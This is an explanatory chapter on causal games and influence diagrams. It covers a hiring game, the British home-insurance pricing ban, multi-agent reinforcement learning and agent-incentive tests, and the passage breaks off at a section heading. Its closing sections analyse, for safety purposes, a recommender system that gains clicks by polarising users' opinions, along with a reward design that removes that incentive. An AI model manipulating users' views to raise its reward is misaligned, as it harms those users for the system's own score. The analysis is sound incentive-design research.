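A structural causal game is a causal game that becomes a structural causal model once the agents have chosen deterministic rules. All the randomness in that model comes from background variables. Each ordinary variable has one, and the background variables are independent of each other. A modeller who has no counterfactual questions can use a plain causal game, which requires knowing less about how each variable works.

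### Why an ordinary causal model is not enough

A variable's mechanism determines its value given its parents. The mechanism is a probability table for a chance variable and a decision rule for a decision. Causal models normally assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing one doesn't change the others, and learning about one reveals nothing about the others. For example, cutting off the water to Jones's sprinkler doesn't affect how rain wets the grass.

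Strategic agents violate both halves of this assumption. Suppose nobody in the hiring game goes to university, and the share of hard-working people falls from a half to a quarter. The firm used to hire non-graduates, but now it does better to reject them, since it loses 3/4 on average by hiring and only 1/4 by rejecting. Its decision rule changes even though nobody interfered with the firm. A causal model that treated the old rule as a fixed table would predict that the firm keeps hiring them. We can also learn about one agent's rule from another's. If we hear that the firm hires exactly four in five non-graduates, and believe the game is in equilibrium, we can conclude that half of the hard-working people go to university.

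### Adding the mechanisms to the graph

Hammond and colleagues deal with this by drawing the mechanisms as extra nodes, which produces a mechanised graph. We can build one for the hiring game in four steps.

1. Start with the MAID from the previous section.
2. Give each of its five variables a mechanism variable as an extra parent. Three of these hold the share of hard-working people, the worker's payoffs and the firm's payoffs. The other two hold the worker's and the firm's decision rules.
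3. Draw an arrow into each decision rule from each of the other four mechanism variables, since an agent might take any of them into account. This adds eight arrows.
4. Remove the arrows that make no difference. The worker needs to know the firm's rule, but given that rule, the payoffs that led the firm to adopt it don't matter. The arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule therefore goes, and so does the one from the worker's payoffs to the firm's rule.

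Six arrows between mechanisms remain. The share of hard-working people points to both decision rules, each agent's payoffs point to its own rule, and the two rules point to each other. The two rules now form a loop, although the graph of ordinary variables still has none.

We also have to say how the agents choose their decision rules, using a rationality relation for each decision. For each combination of values of the mechanisms that the choice depends on, the relation lists one or more rules that the agent might adopt. Under the best-response relation, these are all the rules that maximise the agent's expected utility given the rest of the game. Other relations could describe agents who choose at random or settle for a good enough result. The relation is an assumption about the agents that the graph does not establish.

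A rational outcome is a policy profile that satisfies all the relations. In the hiring game, where each agent makes one decision, the rational outcomes under best response are the Nash equilibria found in the previous section. There can be one rational outcome, several or none, depending on the game and the relations.

### Which mechanisms matter to a decision?

A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of rules the agent might adopt. This definition extends Koller and Milch's strategic relevance to cover payoffs and probability tables as well as other agents' rules, and it makes relevance depend on which rationality relation we assume.

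The arrow from the share of hard-working people to the worker's rule shows why the relation matters. Workers know their own temperament, but their rule can still depend on how many others share it, because a Nash best response puts no condition on situations that never arise. If there were no lazy people, a rule that sent lazy people to university with no benefit would not lower the worker's expected utility, so it would count as a best response. Once some people are lazy, it no longer does. Koller and Milch's definition of strategic relevance requires sensible behaviour even in situations that never arise, so this arrow disappears under that definition.

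We can still read relevance off the graph with the d-separation test used for strategic relevance. For Nash best responses, we also check whether the mechanism can affect the probability of the agent's observations. If neither test finds that a mechanism matters, it is irrelevant whatever the game's parameter values. Hammond and colleagues show how to derive similar tests for other rationality relations by working out which probabilities an agent of that kind needs to know.

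### Why the answer is a set

Suppose we learn that a worker went to university and want to know the worker's expected utility. We compute it separately for each rational outcome in which this could have happened, which excludes the equilibrium where nobody studies. In the mixed equilibrium, only hard-working people study and all of them get the job, so the expected utility is 4. In the equilibrium where everyone studies, it is 7/2. The answer is the set {7/2, 4}.

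Learning the worker's decision rule is different from learning what one worker did. If we know that workers always study, whatever their temperament, only one equilibrium is possible and the answer is 7/2.

An observation can rule out an equilibrium, but it doesn't make the remaining ones more or less likely, because the modeller never gave them probabilities. In one of the two that remain, everyone goes to university, and in the other only a quarter of workers do. Meeting a graduate is therefore some evidence for the first, but the set of remaining equilibria doesn't reflect this.

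### Secret and announced interventions

An intervention on a mechanism variable is pre-policy. Its effects pass along the arrows between mechanisms, so the agents can adapt. An intervention on an ordinary variable is post-policy and leaves all the other decision rules as they were. We compute a pre-policy intervention by changing the game and then solving it, and a post-policy one by solving the game and then changing it. The distinction depends on whether the agents know about the intervention when they choose their policies, not on its date. A secret order from ten years ago is post-policy if the agents still haven't heard of it, while a law announced today for next year is pre-policy.

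Suppose someone secretly forces a worker to go to university. The firm doesn't know, so it keeps its old rule. Let x be the probability that it hires a graduate. Being forced to study is no evidence of a person's temperament, so the worker is hard-working with probability 1/2, and the degree lowers the worker's utility by 3/2 on average. The worker's expected utility is therefore 5x − 3/2.

In the mixed equilibrium and in the one where everyone studies, the firm hires every graduate, so x = 1 and the worker gets 7/2. In the equilibrium where nobody studies, the firm never meets a graduate and x can be anything from 0 to 1. The full answer is therefore that the worker's utility can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues and Fox give only the two endpoints, but the list of equilibria in Hammond and colleagues includes every value of x from 0 to 1.

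Trembling-hand perfection doesn't narrow the interval. If lazy people go to university by mistake exactly twice as often as hard-working ones, a graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3, and the firm is willing to hire graduates with any probability. Data from this labour market wouldn't narrow it either, because no graduate has ever applied.

Now suppose the state announces a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. The firm can no longer infer temperament from a degree, since half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates are hard-working, so it hires everyone. Workers get 5 minus an average cost of 3/4, which is 17/4, and this is the only answer. No equilibrium of the original game has workers tossing a coin, so if we had observed this rule rather than imposed it, the set of answers would be empty.

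These two examples differ both in what changes and in who knows about it. To separate these differences, the table gives the worker's expected utility for three changes, each both announced and secret. Hammond and colleagues work out the entries for the secret order and the announced lottery, and the others follow from the same payoffs and equilibria.

| Change | Announced in advance | Secret |
|---|---|---|
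| Everyone has to go to university | 7/2 | −3/2 to 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half to university | 17/4 | 7/4 to 17/4 |
| A degree costs the worker nothing | 5 | 17/4 or 5 |

The bottom row tests the second requirement from the opening section. If everyone knows that degrees are free, a degree cannot separate hard-working people from lazy ones. Everybody studies if the firm favours graduates, and nobody does if it favours non-graduates. Either way, half the people in the pool are hard-working, so the firm hires them all. If it treats the two groups alike, the only rule it can keep to is to hire everyone. The worker gets 5 in every case.

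If the state instead refunds the cost as a surprise, the refund comes after people have chosen their rules. In the mixed equilibrium, the quarter of workers who study each save 1, so the average rises from 4 to 17/4. In the other two equilibria, everyone gets a job, which is worth 5 without the cost of a degree. The causal game passes the test, though one of its two forecasts still depends on the equilibrium.

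### What would have happened otherwise?

The test for the third requirement was whether the firm would have hired a rejected applicant if the same person had had a degree. Hammond and colleagues answer such questions in a structural causal game with the three steps we used for the sprinkler, called abduction, action and prediction.

- Abduction. In a game, we update separately for each rational outcome that could have produced the evidence. Here only the mixed equilibrium could have, since in the others either every non-graduate gets a job or there are no non-graduates. A non-graduate in the mixed equilibrium is hard-working with probability 1/3.
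- Action. We give the applicant a degree and keep the firm's rule, because we are imagining a change that the firm could not have adapted to.
- Prediction. The firm in this equilibrium hires every graduate, so it would certainly have hired the applicant.

The answer is unusually neat because a rejection reveals which equilibrium the firm is in. Hammond and colleagues ask a vaguer question: if a worker didn't go to university, how well off would they have been if they had? They give 7/2 as the only answer, but their equilibria allow others. In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of non-graduates are lazy, so the average cost of a degree for them is 5/3 and the answer is 10/3. In the equilibrium where nobody studies, the firm's plan for graduates is never tested, so the answer can again be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. That interval contains 10/3, so it is the full answer.

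### Agents who choose at random

Counterfactuals get harder when the agent would have chosen at random in the imagined situation. Suppose a firm hires 80% of non-graduates and 90% of graduates, and has just rejected a non-graduate. (These rates aren't an equilibrium of the hiring game, but they make the problem easy to see.) Whether the firm would have hired the same person if they had had a degree depends on how it randomises, and at least three methods are consistent with these rates.

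- The firm rolls one ten-sided die per applicant. It hires a non-graduate on 1 to 8 and a graduate on 1 to 9. The rejected applicant must have rolled a 9 or a 10, so a degree would have helped with probability 1/2.
- It rolls one die but hires graduates on 2 to 10. A degree would then certainly have helped.
- It keeps separate dice for graduates and non-graduates. The rejection says nothing about the other die, so the answer is 9/10.

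We could not distinguish these methods from data on whom the firm hires, however much we collected. A decision rule specifies only the probabilities, and in general infinitely many deterministic mechanisms produce the same probabilities.

Hammond and colleagues therefore assume that the agent has a separate, independent random draw for every situation it might observe and for every decision rule it might use. They intend this assumption for cases where the modeller has no other knowledge of the mechanism. It corresponds to the separate dice and fits a behavioural policy, in which an agent randomises anew at each decision.

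The part about different decision rules has odd consequences. If the firm had hired 81% of non-graduates instead of 80%, there would have been a new draw under the assumption, so a non-graduate hired under the old rule would have had a 19% chance of being rejected under the more generous one. Most people would expect a more generous firm to hire everyone it hired before, plus a few more. A modeller who knows the firm ranks applicants by a score should model the score instead.

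### Which decision rules carry over?

We can infer something from the evidence about the rules the agents actually used. If they could have adapted to the imagined change, we also have to decide how much of what we inferred still holds in the imagined world.

The simplest approach is to solve the whole game again and ignore what we learned about the old rules. Hammond and colleagues call this the simplicity principle and use it for most of their work, but it can discard good evidence. Suppose two unconnected towns each play the hiring game, and a firm in Northtown has rejected a non-graduate, so we know that Northtown is in the mixed equilibrium. We then ask what would have happened if Southtown had announced a lottery. Under the simplicity principle, we solve Northtown's game again too, so the share of its workers who study could again be 0%, 25% or 100%.

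The alternative, called the closest possible world principle, is to keep as many of the old rules as possible. Fox's algorithm for this first keeps every rule that isn't downstream of the change. It then goes through the remaining decisions in order, taking those on a common loop together, and compares the possible rational responses before and after the change. If they are the same, the old rules stay. In the example, Northtown's share stays at 25%.

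### Breaking complicated interventions into simple ones

So far either all the agents have known about a change or none of them have. Real changes often reach some people and not others. A worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that the worker doesn't know about. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They build every intervention from four primitive operations:

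1. fix an ordinary variable, or give it a new table and perhaps new parents;
2. fix a mechanism variable, or replace the rationality relation behind a decision rule;
3. add an ordinary variable;
4. remove an ordinary variable.

They prove that each operation is a legitimate intervention and that every intervention is some combination of them. The second part holds because one can turn any game into another by adding all the new game's variables, removing all the old ones and attaching the right rationality relations. The four kinds of operation are therefore always enough, but the theorem doesn't show that a short sequence of them will do. The first operation is included only for convenience, since it is equivalent to removing a variable and adding a new version of it.

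Mishra and colleagues also prove that one can always arrange the changes in stages so that each agent's view of the game appears at some stage, though some stages may undo earlier changes. At each stage, their algorithm solves the game, fixes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes, and makes the next changes. It picks one rational outcome at random each time, so a single run yields only one of the possible answers. The computation is intractable in general, and their examples are all small.

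One use is to represent commitment, where an agent gains by binding itself to a policy before the others choose. In their example, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. Each pair of payoffs lists the leader's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays top, because it is better whatever the follower does. The follower replies with left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between top and bottom, the follower still prefers right and the leader averages 3.5. The best commitment is to play top with probability 2/3. The follower is then just willing to play right, and the leader averages 3⅔.

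In the mechanised graph, committing means fixing the leader's decision rule and letting the follower see it. If the leader commits to bottom but the follower never finds out, the follower still plays left. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in this case as 2, but their table lists the payoff for bottom and left as only 1, so a secret commitment is worse for the leader than no commitment.

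### Redesigning the game

The same operations are useful for mechanism design, which means changing the rules of a game so that self-interested agents produce a result the designer wants. The designer might want the firm's hiring rule not to depend on how workers decide whether to study. Ordering the firm to reject everyone would achieve this but take the decision away from the firm. Making everyone go to university also works, because it cuts the arrows into the university variable, so the worker's rule no longer matters to the firm.

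Hiding degrees from the firm has the same side effect. It removes an arrow between two ordinary variables, which also removes an arrow between two mechanisms, because a firm that can't see degrees has no use for knowing the worker's rule. With the payoffs used here, the firm then hires everyone and nobody studies. The worker gets 5 and the firm gets 1/2. Compared with any equilibrium of the original game, the worker does at least as well and the firm loses nothing.

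Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring the robustness of a dependency between two mechanisms by the smallest number of ordinary variables one would have to change to break it, which can be worked out from the graph alone. A missing arrow guarantees independence whatever the payoffs and probabilities are, but a remaining arrow may have no effect under the actual ones.

Other design goals involve numbers. Suppose the goal is that workers are at least as likely to get a job in every equilibrium of the new game as in any equilibrium of the old one. The old game has equilibria in which everyone gets a job, so the new one must guarantee a job to all. Mishra and colleagues reach this goal by moving the game to a town where everyone is hard-working, and they admit that no government could do that. Announcing free degrees reaches it too, by the calculation above, if somebody else pays for them. Leaving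 the game alone does not, because in the mixed equilibrium only 17 in 20 workers get a job. (Mishra and colleagues give 9 in 10, which is the figure for hard-working people only.)

An intervention that reaches only some agents can backfire on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each get one year if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other gets five years. Both confess, for a total of four years. Now someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that they will both go free if both stay silent. Alice sees two equilibria, mutual silence and mutual confession. If she picks between silence and confession at random while Bob confesses as before, the expected total rises to four and a half years.

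The offer of a reward has made the outcome worse. But Alice's silence makes sense only if she thinks Bob has also heard the offer. If she knew he hadn't, she would expect him to confess and would do the same. The four operations can describe who sees which change, but not what each agent believes the others have seen.

### Other ways to combine causes and games

One could instead add causal reasoning directly to game trees, where an intervention replaces the probabilities at some of the branching points. Hammond and colleagues show that this works for some questions but has limitations for others. A tree puts all variables in a single order, so the new rule an intervention introduces can respond only to variables that come earlier. Some variables may have no value on some branches. Answers to counterfactual questions can also change when one redraws the same game with its moves in a different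 order, unless all the randomness comes at the top of the tree, as it does in a structural causal game.

The closest earlier framework is settable systems, which White and Chalak developed for causal models that involve optimisation, equilibrium and learning. To cope with loops, it splits each variable into a response, which the variable's causes determine, and a setting, which acts on other variables. The modeller has to specify how agents choose their actions and, if there are several equilibria, how one is selected. As Hammond and colleagues describe it, this suits questions about the details of a learning algorithm, but it doesn't capture the range of equilibria that a game can have, and it has no counterpart to subgames or equilibrium refinements. A modeller who knows how the firm and the workers arrived at their current behaviour can use a settable system to get a single forecast for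 the secret university order. If the modeller knows only the players' payoffs and what they observe, there is no basis for a single forecast, and the interval from −3/2 to 7/2 better reflects what is known.

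## How have causal games done on practical problems?

The hiring game is invented, so nobody can check its forecasts. Hammond and colleagues also built a causal game of a real market, British home insurance, and used it to work out the effects of a new rule. The regulator has since published data on what happened.

### Two insurers and one customer

British home insurers used to offer new customers a low price and raise it at each renewal. People who shopped around every year paid less than those who never did, but spent time doing it. Since January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has banned insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. The FCA expected that under the ban fewer people would switch, new customers would pay more, renewing customers would pay less, and customers as a whole would be better off.

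The game's three agents are two firms and a customer who already has a policy with one of them. The larger firm is assumed to have 60% of customers and the smaller 40%. The other numbers come from market data for 2013–18. Both firms know which of them insures the customer, and they quote prices in whole pounds at the same time. The customer sees both quotes and then renews, switches or goes without insurance.

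A policy costs a firm £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. For the 72% of customers who are savvy, switching is as bad as paying another £38. The other 28% are inert and never switch. The firms can't tell the two types apart.

The graph has an information link from the customer's current insurer to each firm's price, and the ban removes both. The ban is a pre-policy intervention because the firms know about it when they set their prices.

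Before the ban, competition pushes the price for new customers down to £206. The current insurer can charge £38 more than its rival before a savvy customer gains by leaving, so renewing customers pay £244. A savvy customer ends up £52 ahead whether they renew (296 − 244) or switch (296 − 206 − 38).

In Hammond and colleagues' analysis, the larger firm charges everyone £288 after the ban and the smaller firm charges £250. One can reconstruct these figures from the smaller firm's options. It could charge its own customers the full £296 and earn 0.4 × 90 = £36 per customer in the market, or it could cut its price to attract the larger firm's savvy customers and win 83.2% of the market. The price cut earns more than £36 only if the new price is at least £250. The larger firm can therefore charge £250 + £38 = £288 without giving the smaller firm a reason to undercut it.

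The larger firm's customers are then £8 ahead and the smaller firm's £46 ahead, which averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = £23.20. (Hammond and colleagues print 23.12.) A rule meant to help customers has cost them an average of £28.80 each. The firms prefer high prices to competing for each other's customers because so many customers are inert and switching is so costly for the rest.

The result reverses if the savvy customers' switching cost also falls to zero, for instance because the regulator makes it easier to stop a policy renewing automatically. Both firms then charge £224 and the customer is £72 ahead, £20 more than before the ban.

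The forecast for switching also depends on giving several possible outcomes equal weight, which nothing in the game justifies. At £244, savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. Depending on which firms' customers leave, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of all customers switch, and Hammond and colleagues average the four to get 36%. After the ban, only the larger firm's savvy customers are indifferent, so either 0% or 43.2% of all customers switch, an average of 21.6%. Without the averaging, the effect of the ban could range from a fall of 72 percentage points to a rise of 43.2.

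### The stated prices are not equilibria

Hammond and colleagues assume that the agents play a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, but the prices after the ban aren't one, because one of the firms could earn more by changing its price. If the larger firm's savvy customers stay, the smaller firm earns £17.60 per customer in the market (0.4 × £44), but could earn £35.60 by raising its price to £295, without losing any customers. If the savvy customers leave, the larger firm earns £13.78 from its inert customers, but could keep everyone and earn £48.60 by charging £287.

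No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium either. When no customers are switching, the cheaper firm gains by raising its price until both prices are close to £296, at which point the smaller firm gains by undercutting. When customers are switching, the firm losing them gains by cutting its price. The firms therefore randomise their prices in any equilibrium.

The ban still hurts customers in those equilibria. A firm can be sure of keeping all its customers by charging £37 more than the lowest price its rival might set. It will therefore never set a price that would earn it less than that, even if it won every savvy customer. Raising one firm's minimum price raises the other's. Starting from £206, the minimums rise to £261 for the larger firm and £249 for the smaller, so everyone pays more than the old £244.

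The forecast for switching is wrong, because the ban increases switching when the model is solved correctly. Before the ban, a firm whose savvy customers leave at £244 earns only £10.64 per existing customer, but it could earn £37 by charging £243 and keeping them all. So in the only equilibrium at the stated prices, nobody switches. After the ban, random prices sometimes differ by enough to make switching worthwhile.

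Removing switching costs still benefits customers, but by about £9 on average rather than £20. If both firms charged £224, at least one would earn more by charging its inert customers £296. In the equilibrium where the firms randomize their prices, the larger firm earns £15.12, which it can always get from its inert customers, and the smaller earns about £14.17. Customers then pay an average of about £235, which is £206 plus the firms' combined earnings of £29.29.

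### What happened after the ban

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) evaluated the new rules for the FCA in *Evaluation Paper 25/2*. They collected policies from early 2019 to early 2024 from 16 home insurers, which together had about 80% of the market. The table compares their averages with the figures Hammond and colleagues published for the ban alone.

| | Causal game, before and after | Home insurance data, before and after |
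|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206, £250 | £177, £222 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244, £250 or £288 | £272, £272 |
| Customers who switch | 36%, 21.6% | 26%, 25% |

The last row counts everyone who left their insurer in 2020 and in 2022, including a few who gave up insurance altogether. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

The game's forecast for new customers was close. It predicted that their price would rise by £44, and the price rose by £46. But the FCA had also expected a rise, and inflation alone would have produced some of it. For renewing customers, the game's prediction differed from the FCA's. The price for renewing customers stayed flat even though insurers' expected cost of claims rose by 49%, which fits the FCA's view better. Average home premiums also fell by between 7% and 12% in the first quarter after the ban.

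Simple averages can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of inflation or the pandemic. The new rules applied to every insurer, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Chan and colleagues instead compared groups of policies whose renewal prices had risen steeply before the ban with groups whose prices hadn't. They estimate that the rules cut the average price of car insurance by £6.63. For home insurance, they found no statistically significant effect. They warn that their method could have missed a small effect, but the £29 increase in the published solution is not small.

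This still doesn't refute the model, because on the day of the ban, insurers also had to make it easier to cancel automatic renewal. The real policy therefore falls somewhere between the two interventions in the game, one of which raises average prices while the other lowers them. An effect near zero is consistent with some mixture of the two. Someone would have to measure how far switching costs fell before the model could give a forecast that could be proved wrong.

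The data show a problem with treating the market as a one-shot game. Before the ban, new customers paid £177 on average, less than the £206 a policy costs to supply in the model. The two figures come from different years, but the FCA also describes the old introductory deals as unsustainably cheap. An insurer accepts a loss in the first year because it expects to recover it at later renewals. The causal game has no later renewals, so it leaves out the main reason for the practice the FCA banned.

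The model also lets each firm choose only its price. Chan and colleagues describe two ways real insurers might get around the rules. A firm with several brands can price one cheaply until it has enough customers, raise that brand's price for everyone, and start again with another. Or it can launch a basic version of a policy for new customers and leave existing ones on the more expensive version. A causal game can only predict how agents will choose among the options the modeller included in the diagram.

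### Guiding one agent in a team

AI researchers have used MAIDs to design training methods for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. When several agents learn together, they can settle into an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another one. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by guiding a single agent and letting the others adapt to it.

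One example involves two companies that share a warehouse. Each can organise its robots to save space or to work fast. Both get 9 if they both save space and 5 if they both go for speed. If they differ, the one saving space gets 3 and the other gets 6. There are two pure equilibria, and the worse one is stable because a company that switches to saving space alone drops from 5 to 3. If someone pays company A a bonus of more than 2 for saving space, that becomes A's best option whatever B does, and B then does best to save space too.

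In the experiments, the researchers picked the guided agent by hand. This agent received a bonus for pursuing an extra goal. It also had a neural network, the pre-policy module, added to turn its observations and its latest bonus into an input for its decisions. In the diagram, this module is a new decision node with an arrow into the agent's own decision.

Liu and colleagues used two environments. In the first, three agents move around a plane and try to cover three landmarks without colliding. The extra goal was to approach a particular landmark, or the one farthest from the other two agents. The second is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Here the extra goal was to follow a convention that human players use, such as warning a partner who holds a five, because there is only one five of each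 colour.

They compared the method with:

- the same learning algorithms without any guidance (IQL, VDN and QMIX for the landmarks; IPPO, MAPPO and two versions of PQN for Hanabi);
- an agent that received the bonus but had no pre-policy module;
- a version that guided every agent;
- LIIR and LAIES, two earlier methods that give every agent an extra reward.

The scores come from five runs of each method and appear as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals, without a table of final scores. On the main task, teams with one guided agent did better than LIIR and LAIES. The bonus without the module made the agent pursue the extra goal, but the team then did worse on the main task. Guiding every agent worked about as well as guiding one on the main task, but less well on the extra goal. In four-player Hanabi, guiding one agent beat both unguided learning and guiding every agent.

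Unguided agents that shared one set of network weights often did about as well as the guided team. The guided team was also no better than these agents in a Hanabi test that added slight noise to the agents' observations only after training.

Liu and colleagues' MAIDs led to a prediction about which learning algorithms would work. The relevance graph has a loop when no agent on the team is guided, but not when one agent is. Agents that learn separately should therefore do much better once one of them is guided. In the landmark task, separate learners with guidance did about as well as VDN, which trains the agents jointly, and the results in Hanabi were similar.

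The missing loop probably does not explain this. The guided agent still receives the team's reward, which depends on what its teammates do. By the d-separation test, the teammates' decision rules remain relevant to its decision, so the loop should still exist. In the warehouse game, company A can ignore B only because the bonus is larger than 2, which a graph does not show. The Hanabi bonus also encodes human knowledge of how to play well, which the unguided agents had to discover for themselves. Liu and colleagues say that their method assumes a complete and correct diagram, and they leave learning one from data to future work.

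### A deterrence game

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) uses a causal game to explain its subject to policy analysts. In the game, a country is militarily strong or weak with equal probability, and it sends an adversary either an explicit or a vague threat of retaliation. The adversary sees both the country's strength and the message, then decides whether to attack. The country gets 1 if there is no attack, 0 if it is attacked while strong and −1 if it is attacked while weak. The adversary gains 1 by attacking a weak country and loses 1,000 by attacking a strong one.

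The game has eight equilibria. Vonk and colleagues choose one in which the country sends an explicit threat only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the country is weak. Anyone who observes an explicit threat can infer that the country is strong and will get a payoff of 1. But if its allies force it to send an explicit threat even when it is weak, the threat reveals nothing about its strength. Half the time the country is weak and the adversary attacks, so the country gets 0 on average.

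That clearly shows the difference between seeing and intervening, but the full answer is again a set, because the result depends on the equilibrium. In two of the eight equilibria, the country sends a vague message when strong, and the adversary plans to attack a strong country that sends an explicit one. A forced threat then gives an average payoff of −1/2. Subgame perfection rules out these two equilibria, because the adversary would lose 1,000 by attacking and so wouldn't carry out its plan.

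We can learn little about deterrence from the example, because sending a message carries no penalty and the adversary can already see how strong the country is. As long as nobody forces a message, the adversary attacks a weak country and leaves a strong one alone in all eight equilibria. In this model, hiding the country's strength would deter the adversary better than any threat, because an attack would then have an average payoff of −499.5 and the adversary would never attack.

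The payoffs are invented, and Vonk and colleagues themselves say that practical applications of causal games remain limited. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) applies the formalism to another security problem, hostile acts that stop short of open war.

### What a real test would need

The deterrence game is an illustration, and the reinforcement learning experiments test a way of training software. Only the insurance game yields a forecast about people that can be compared with data, and it hardly uses the causal part of the theory. Hammond and colleagues concede that applying the ban essentially means solving a slightly different game, which ordinary game theory can also do. A successful forecast would have supported their assumptions about insurers more than causal games as a method.

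The FCA's data would allow a stricter test, because insurers differed in how steeply they raised renewal prices before the ban. A modeller could estimate each insurer's costs and share of inert customers from the 2019–21 data, forecast which insurers' prices would change most, and compare the forecast with prices from 2022 on. Testing the distinction between announced and secret interventions would require a different case, in which some firms knew about a change when they set their prices and others did not.

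## When does an agent have an incentive to control something?

So far we have had to solve a game to learn anything about the agents in it. People who check AI systems for safety often begin with a simpler question, such as whether a system would gain by changing its users' opinions. The fourth requirement was that a user of the model could answer such questions without running every scenario. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) shows how to narrow down which incentives an agent could have from the graph alone. The method applies to causal influence diagrams (CIDs), which are causal games with one agent. In its basic form, the agent makes a single decision.

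### Four ways a variable can matter

Mr Jones's garden can be modelled as a CID with one decision, whether to run the sprinkler. As before, wet grass adds 10 to his utility, watering subtracts 4, and he sees the weather before deciding, so his utility averages 7.2.

In the definitions below, D is the decision, U is the agent's total utility, and an optimal policy π* is one that maximises expected utility.

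A variable X has *value of information* if the agent could do better by observing X before deciding than by deciding without it:

max E_π[U] over policies that may depend on X > max E_π[U] over policies that may not

Rain has value of information for Jones, who would average only 6 if he couldn't see the weather. A variable X can have value of information for a decision D only if X is not downstream of D, and D and the agent's other observations do not d-separate X from the utilities that D can affect.

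There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy reacts to some change in X. Formally, for every optimal policy π* there is a value x and a setting ε of the background variables such that D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε), where D_x is the agent's decision after X is set to x. The graph test is that a directed path leads from X to one of the agent's observations (possibly X itself) that passes the test for value of information.

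*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses response incentives to look for discrimination. In its toy example, a program predicts a driver's risk of an accident from home address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded. Age also affects accidents, but it doesn't affect anything the program observes. Marital status is unrelated to accidents. The test therefore rules out a response incentive for age and marital status, but not for race. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing to the prediction once the program has the address, but a program that makes good use of addresses may still respond to race.

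*Value of control* means that the agent could do better if it could set X as well as make its decision:

max E_π[U] over π < max E_π[U_g] over π and g

where g is any rule for setting X given its parents, and U_g is the utility when X follows that rule. Jones would get 10 every day if he could make it rain, so the rain has a value of control of 2.8. To test for this on the graph, we delete the information links that have no value of information and look for a directed path from X to a utility. Without the deletion, the path might run through an observation that the agent has no reason to use.

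Value of control takes no account of what the agent is able to do. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring one about. An *instrumental control incentive* requires both that X matters to the agent and that the agent can affect it. There is one on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a possible observation pa_D and an alternative choice d such that

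E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa_D]

Here X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. On the left-hand side, the agent acts as it really does, but X takes the value X_d. On a dry day, Jones waters and gets 6. If he paid for the water but the grass were as dry as it would have been with the sprinkler off, he would get −4. The two numbers differ, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the grass.

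| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wet grass | no | no | yes | yes |
| Slippery garden path | no | no | no | no |

### Why there has to be a directed path

The graph test for an instrumental control incentive is whether a directed path D → … → X → … → U runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. Both halves of the path are necessary. If no directed path leads from D to X, the agent's choice doesn't affect X, so X_d is the same as X and the two sides of the formula are equal. This is why Jones has no such incentive on the rain. If no directed path leads from X to a utility, setting X to any value doesn't affect U. The garden path fails the test for this reason, even though Jones makes it slippery.

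Carey and colleagues also prove that the test can't be made stricter. For any graph with such a path, they construct a model with binary variables in which the incentive exists. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets 1. If X took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, everything after it on the path, including the utility, would be 0.

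This works only if the arrows represent causes. If a network fitted the same observations but had an arrow from the slippery garden path to the wet grass, the test could wrongly imply that Jones might want to make the path slippery. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention a related formal result that one can infer some incentives only from a causal model.

### A recommender that polarises its users

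Many people worry that a social media system rewarded for clicks will change its users to make them click more. In the simplest CID of this problem, the system chooses which posts to show, the posts affect users' opinions, and the opinions affect clicks, which are the system's utility. The CID therefore has a directed path from the decision through users' opinions to the utility.

We can add some invented numbers. Every user starts out neutral. Balanced posts leave 10% of users polarised, and polarising posts leave 60% polarised. A neutral user yields 1 click and a polarised one 2. The expected clicks per user are

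- balanced posts: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1
- polarising posts: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6

The system therefore shows polarising posts. If it showed them but users held the opinions they would have had after seeing balanced posts, it would get only 1.1 clicks, so the extra half a click comes entirely from changing users' opinions.

Any selection of posts will affect opinions to some extent, so Carey and colleagues cut the second half of the directed path instead. They reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' *original* opinions. In our example everyone was originally neutral, so the model predicts 1 click for either kind of post. Polarising people no longer changes the score, so the system is now indifferent between the two kinds of post.

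The predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions, but they could if the click data come from people who have already seen hundreds of posts. Carey and colleagues suggest a prediction model that treats each post separately, or one trained on users who each saw only one post. They also warn that if a designer removes the incentive to change political opinions but leaves an incentive to increase a proxy, such as the time people spend in partisan groups, the system may well choose the same posts.

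### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

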